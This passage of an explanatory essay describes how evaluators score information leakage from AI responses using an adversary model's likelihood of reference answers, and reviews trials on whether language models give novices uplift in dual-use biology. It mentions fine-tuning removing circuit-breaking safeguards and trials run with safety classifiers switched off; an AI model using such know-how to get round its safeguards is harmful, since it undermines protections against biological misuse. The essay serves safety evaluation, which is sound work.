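| Reward equal to its log-likelihood | 43.3% | −0.79 |

Fine-tuning on the answers greatly increased their likelihood but slightly lowered accuracy. The model rewarded for correct answers solved about three times as many problems as the fine-tuned one, yet gave the reference answers a much lower average likelihood. The three rewarded models had similar accuracy but very different likelihoods.

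Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a model rewarded only for correct answers gains almost nothing from raising a right answer's probability from zero to 0.01. It can therefore become extremely confident in its mistakes, and a few of these can dominate the average log-likelihood. Part of the difference also arose because the researchers scored each answer after a single attempt at reasoning. On DeepScaleR, another mathematics set, using 32 attempts raised this model's log-likelihood from −2.77 to −2.01, still below the −1.01 for the fine-tuned model, which solved only a third as many problems.

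These results compare different models, while a leakage score compares one model with itself. Likelihood and accuracy may well rise together more often within one model. The results still show why evaluators should not use reference-answer likelihood to decide which of several adversary models is most capable, and why they should report accuracy alongside it.

### What a text conveys depends on the reader

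Suppose a response gives the location of the first Granny Smith tree only as 33.8° south, 151.1° east. This reveals New South Wales to a reader who can place coordinates on a map, but almost nothing to one who can't. The response might raise the probability one adversary model assigns to the reference answer from 0.18 to 0.90, a gain of 1.61 nats, while raising another's from 0.18 to 0.20, a gain of 0.11.

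Standard information theory does not distinguish these readers, because it assumes unlimited ability to compute. An encrypted message and its key together contain as much information as the decrypted text, even if the reader has no idea how to use the key. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues fix a set of predictors that represents what a reader can do. They then define

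usable information = lowest average surprisal without the text − lowest average surprisal with the text

where both minimums are over the predictors in that set. A more capable set of predictors can extract information from the text that a weaker one can't.

Processing a text can therefore increase its usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, lets an ordinary reader understand it, even though it adds no information for an ideal reader. So an adversary model that first converts the coordinates into a place name could have a much higher after score than one that reads the original response. The idealized proof by Glukhov and colleagues does not rule this out.

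Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to single examples in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They fine-tune one model to predict answers from the text and another to predict them from an empty input, then take the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the correct answer. The leakage log ratio is the same quantity, except that leakage evaluators normally prompt one model twice without training it for the task. The leakage score therefore measures what a particular model extracts from the responses with a particular prompt. A better model, or the same model after fine-tuning, could extract more even when the score is low.

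O'Brien and colleagues tested this separation between having knowledge and being able to use it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Models trained on filtered data performed well when the abstract was in the prompt.

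Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, impaired the models' answers even when the prompt contained the information. Fine-tuning removed this protection, so no model resisted the combination of fine-tuning and an abstract.

Models with such safeguards are poor adversary models because both of their scores could be low even for responses that would tell a person everything. A filtered model without circuit breaking avoids this problem, but the test did not show whether it could combine facts from several responses, since one abstract was enough to answer each question.

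### Scoring after reasoning

Combining facts often takes several steps, so a model that has to answer immediately may fail even if the responses contain everything it needs. Evaluators can let the adversary model reason first and then score the reference answer. Researchers who train models to reason already do this on harmless questions. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the researchers replace that answer with the reference answer and compute its probability given the reasoning. If the reasoning leads towards the right answer, the probability should be high, and the model receives a larger reward.

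The methods differ mainly in the score they use. VeriFree (Zhou et al., 2025) uses the reference answer's probability, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses its log-likelihood. *RLPR* (2025) uses the ordinary average of the token probabilities because the length-normalized likelihood varied too much and was too sensitive to synonyms. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), RLPR also subtracts the answer's score without the reasoning, much as a leakage evaluator subtracts the before score.

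One improbable token barely lowers the ordinary average of the token probabilities. This keeps the average from penalizing synonyms heavily, but it also makes the average unsuitable for measuring leakage, because the improbable token may be the decisive one. In the earlier example, where nineteen tokens are certain and the decisive one has a probability of one in a million, the average is 0.95, which is even more misleading than the geometric mean of 0.50.

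Training results provide some evidence that likelihood after reasoning tracks the quality of the reasoning. In the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, rewarding log-likelihood raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on MATH from 21.2% to 56.8%, while rewarding correct answers directly raised it to 55.9%. But these rewards only had to separate good reasoning from bad on the same question, whereas a leakage measure should also be comparable between questions and have the right magnitude.

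Long answers gave different results. On mathematical proofs, rewarding the probability of the reference text left Llama's log-likelihood per token almost unchanged (−1.287 before, −1.286 after), while rewarding log-likelihood raised it to −1.112. The probability of a whole proof is so small that rewarding it gave the model almost nothing to learn from. IIL has the same weakness on long answers.

Training Llama on proofs with the log-likelihood reward unexpectedly shortened its reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, and the final likelihood was no better than that of a model fine-tuned without reasoning. Before training, longer reasoning was already associated with a lower log-likelihood for the correct answer, for both proofs and short problems. Reasoning can therefore help a model find an answer while making a specific wording of that answer less likely. For written-out answers, evaluators should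 report scores with and without reasoning.

Evaluators should also let the adversary model reason in both conditions, with and without the responses. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning helps models retrieve simple facts that are otherwise practically out of reach, partly because writing down related facts leads them to the right one. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Suppose an adversary model gives an answer a probability of 0.05 immediately, 0.40 after reasoning about the question alone, and 0.80 after reading the responses and reasoning. Comparing 0.80 with 0.05 gives a log ratio of 2.77 nats, but only 0.69 of that, the log ratio of 0.80 to 0.40, comes from the responses.

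### Averaging over reasoning paths

Because a model can reason differently each time, its overall probability for an answer is the average over all the paths that it might write. Evaluators can estimate this from N samples:

P(answer | prompt) ≈ [P(answer | prompt, path 1) + … + P(answer | prompt, path N)] / N

As with wordings and control texts, they should average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.20 after each of four paths without the responses, and probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.01 and 0.001 after four paths with them. The average rises from 0.20 to 0.45, a log ratio of 0.82 nats. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −1.32 nats, which wrongly suggests that the responses made an adversary less likely to get the answer, when the adversary's chance rose to almost half.

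Even with the right order of operations, using few paths tends to give too low a log-likelihood. For Llama on MATH, going from one path to 32 raised it from −0.79 to −0.68 per token in the model trained on log-likelihood, and from −1.97 to −1.32 in the model trained on probability. The error is larger when the answer's likelihood varies more from path to path. If it varies more when the model is given only the question than when it is also given the responses, the question-only score will be further below its true value, and the leak will look bigger than it is. Evaluators should use the same number of paths for both scores and add more until both settle.

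This method can still miss rare successes. If only one path in a thousand leads to the answer, a sample of 32 paths will miss it 97% of the time. But when a sampled path does lead to the answer, the method computes the probability of the reference text directly, which is less noisy than sampling a final answer and marking it right or wrong.

Reasoning also removes one advantage of likelihood scoring, which is that the model generates no new text. On a hazardous subject, a successful reasoning path may spell out the answer and how to derive it. Evaluators need to restrict access to these transcripts as they do to the reference answers, or delete them once they have the scores.

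## From knowing the answer to being able to act on it

An apple seed grows into a tree whose fruit differs from the parent's. Growers therefore reproduce the Granny Smith by grafting, which means joining a cutting from an existing tree to the roots of another. Suppose some responses raise an adversary model's probability for "by grafting" from 0.10 to 0.95. To produce a tree, a person who learns this answer still needs a cutting taken at the right time of year, compatible roots, two cuts that fit together, and a way to keep the joint from drying out.

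The leakage score measures knowledge of a fact, while the danger lies in the task. To infer danger from a higher score, evaluators need four premises:

1. The answer matters to the task.
2. The person can tell that the answer is right.
3. The other facts that the task requires are available.
4. The person has the skill and the means to act.

### Whether the answer matters and its holder trusts it

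An expert can check whether an answer matters to a task by imagining someone who attempts the task believing the most plausible wrong answer. Someone who thinks the Granny Smith came from Tasmania can graft one just as well, but someone who thinks planting a pip will produce one will fail. Evaluators need a further argument to connect a gain on WMDP's stand-in questions to any task.

An important answer can also be easy to find. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that finding instructions is not the hard part of dangerous biology, because published methods exist for most of the relevant techniques. If the before score is measured from the question alone, a fact on the first page of search results counts as a secret whenever the adversary model doesn't know it. Trials with people usually avoid this problem by giving the comparison group internet access. Leakage evaluators could likewise let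 the adversary model search the internet when they measure the before score.

The question itself also helps the adversary by identifying which fact to look for. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. According to the company that built the benchmark, the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. A reference question may work like such a hint, so a high after score could overstate the ability of someone who has to think of the question unaided.

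People are also poor at telling whether an answer is right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on difficult questions and computer tasks, either with several language models or with the internet alone. When participants said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% with the models and 35% without them. Someone that overconfident may act on a wrong answer.

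Novices can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a right answer, which makes a leak less useful. On several tests, models alone did better than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some participants relied on the models too little, although others may have asked poor questions. An adversary model that treats all its input as true would not account for this loss.

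### Joint requirements and bottlenecks

If a task requires ten facts and a person has an independent 0.9 probability of knowing each, the chance that they know all ten is 0.9^10, or 0.35. The probabilities of completing practical steps multiply in the same way. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven steps that each work half the time, for an overall chance of less than 1%. Making one step certain only doubles the chance, to 1.6%. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person's odds stay extremely low even if a model helps with some of the steps.

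The log ratio fits this arithmetic well. If a person becomes nine times as likely to know one fact and the other probabilities don't change, their chance of knowing all the facts also becomes nine times as high. But the absolute increase depends on how likely they are to know the other facts. Suppose responses raise the probability that a person knows one of ten facts from 0.10 to 0.90. If they know each of the other nine with a probability of 0.9, their chance of knowing all ten rises from 0.04 to 0.35. If that probability is only 0.5, their chance rises from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

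These calculations assume that the facts are independent, but people who know one fact about a subject tend to know others, so the calculations can underestimate the chance that someone knows them all. If nine people in ten know all ten facts and the last person knows none, the chance of knowing any one fact is 0.9, and so is the chance of knowing all ten. The calculations can also overestimate this chance. If each of ten people lacks a different fact, the chance of knowing any one fact is still 0.9, but nobody knows all ten.

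Evaluators can measure the overlap in an adversary model's knowledge by writing the ten facts as a single reference answer and calculating the probability of each fact given the earlier ones. A person's knowledge may overlap differently.

People can also find and correct their errors. If someone can see which step failed and try each step up to three times, a step that works half the time has a 0.875 chance of succeeding. The chance of completing all seven steps then rises from 0.008 to 0.39, provided the attempts are independent. It rises much less if the person can't find the cause of a failure. When a graft fails, for example, it may be unclear whether the cut, the season or the roots were at fault. Someone facing ten yes-or-no choices needs at most ten tests if they can test each choice separately, but could need 1,024 if they can test only complete combinations.

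The multiplication also shows why a small average gain can be dangerous. Suppose a person probably knows nine of the ten facts but almost certainly doesn't know the tenth. The table compares two sets of responses, again assuming independence.

| | Each of nine facts | Tenth fact | Average | All ten known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.812 | 0.8% |
| After responses about the nine | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.893 | 1.8% |
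| After responses about the tenth | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.893 | 32% |

Both sets raise the average probability by 0.081, but only the second removes the bottleneck. Summing the log ratios of the ten facts would show the difference, with totals of 0.86 and 3.73 nats, but only if the evaluators had included a question about the tenth fact. Experts may not know which fact is the bottleneck. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly argues that the real barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

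### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Skill may be a larger barrier than any missing fact. Much of it is tacit: people learn it through practice and struggle to put it into words. Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. No reference answer contains this knowledge, so a leakage score can't measure whether an adversary has it.

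*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether language models help people past such barriers, a randomized trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model part of the process of producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could repeat the tasks as often as they liked. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

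Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so this comparison alone gives a very imprecise estimate of the effect. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but it was not statistically significant. Experts had expected this task to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the novices without models managed it using only the internet.

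Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 20% of novices complete a task unaided, this implies that about 28% would complete it with access, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. That interval ranges from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling.

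A 1.42-fold gain might be modest for one task but large over a long chain of tasks. If each of Olvera's seven steps became 1.42 times as likely to work, the chance of completing them all would rise from 0.8% to 9.1%. But the trial showed no sign of such compounding. For the core sequence of three tasks, the same statistical model estimated a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial also cannot rule out a substantial effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the much lower rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 outside forecasters, including biosecurity and virology experts and people with strong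 forecasting records. The forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them.

The results for intermediate steps were somewhat different. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models may have got people started on work they would eventually have finished, or the models may have helped only with the steps before the bottleneck.

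### Why the result may not hold for newer models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans use the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to challenge the idea that limited manual skill explains the low completion rates. They examined one task in which participants had to choose materials from a supplied stock and decide how to combine them before doing any work by hand.

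Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several candidates, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the manual work may have been much less of a barrier than it first appeared.

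If the other 31 people had also chosen a workable approach and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 60 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose well may also have been better at the laboratory work. Still, the models often gave incorrect advice about which approach to choose, so better answers could have helped some participants get past that step. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced plausible but wrong answers.

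Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. People might still fail to follow the improved advice. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, so their effect on novices' performance is unknown.

Trials of this kind will usually lag behind the newest models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and was one of the trial's organizers, notes in an essay that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. It proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each model.

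It also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do in other settings, because participants are still learning to use the models. In the laboratory trial, for example, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image. Other features of that trial could make its results overstate what a novice could achieve alone. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain the materials or combine the steps into a complete project.

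A pilot study suggests that the choice of model can matter even among those released in 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The task was programming, and everyone used a model, so the result doesn't show how much either model would help in a laboratory.

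### Test scores beside laboratory results

Computer-based trials have found much larger gains than the laboratory trial. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across eight sets of tasks. The paper describes novices with model access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself slightly more than tripled.

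The table sets two of those tests beside two results from the laboratory. The experts could use the internet but not language models.

| | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 55–61% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% | 31.0% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | | |
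| Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | | |

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The range for models alone comes from the Hindustan Times article and describes newer models than the novices used. The two trials still overlap enough for the contrast to be informative. Both gave people leading models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues chose theirs partly for their high scores on this test. Those models produced no detectable gain in completing the core sequence.

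The way the test questions are written may explain part of the gap. Experts write them in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem and describe it before a model can help. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

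One exception among the computer tasks suggests that finding the right source also matters. In a long virology exercise, both groups received the central research paper, and participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues think having the paper removed much of the models' advantage. This result is less reliable than the others because the participants' instructions had an omission and the models sometimes refused to help.

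Developers run trials with people too, and some publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which found that the models gave novices notable help in planning how to acquire biological weapons. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But earlier trials were small, some with only 8 to 10 participants, and someone who writes a better plan may still be unable to carry it out.

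These trials measure the effect of free access to a model, while a leakage score measures the effect of a particular set of responses. Zhang and colleagues come closest to linking the two, because people and models answered the same questions. But they report accuracy, not the likelihood of the reference answers, and Hong and colleagues report completed tasks, so neither trial can show what rise in likelihood corresponds to a given improvement in what people can do.

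Researchers could start measuring that relationship with a harmless task, such as grafting apple trees. They could prepare several sets of responses about grafting, some of which should omit an essential fact. They would score each set with an adversary model, randomly assign novices to read one set each, then test what the novices had learned and count how many of their grafts survived. If the scores predict test results but not graft survival, the scores reflect knowledge that novices can't yet use.
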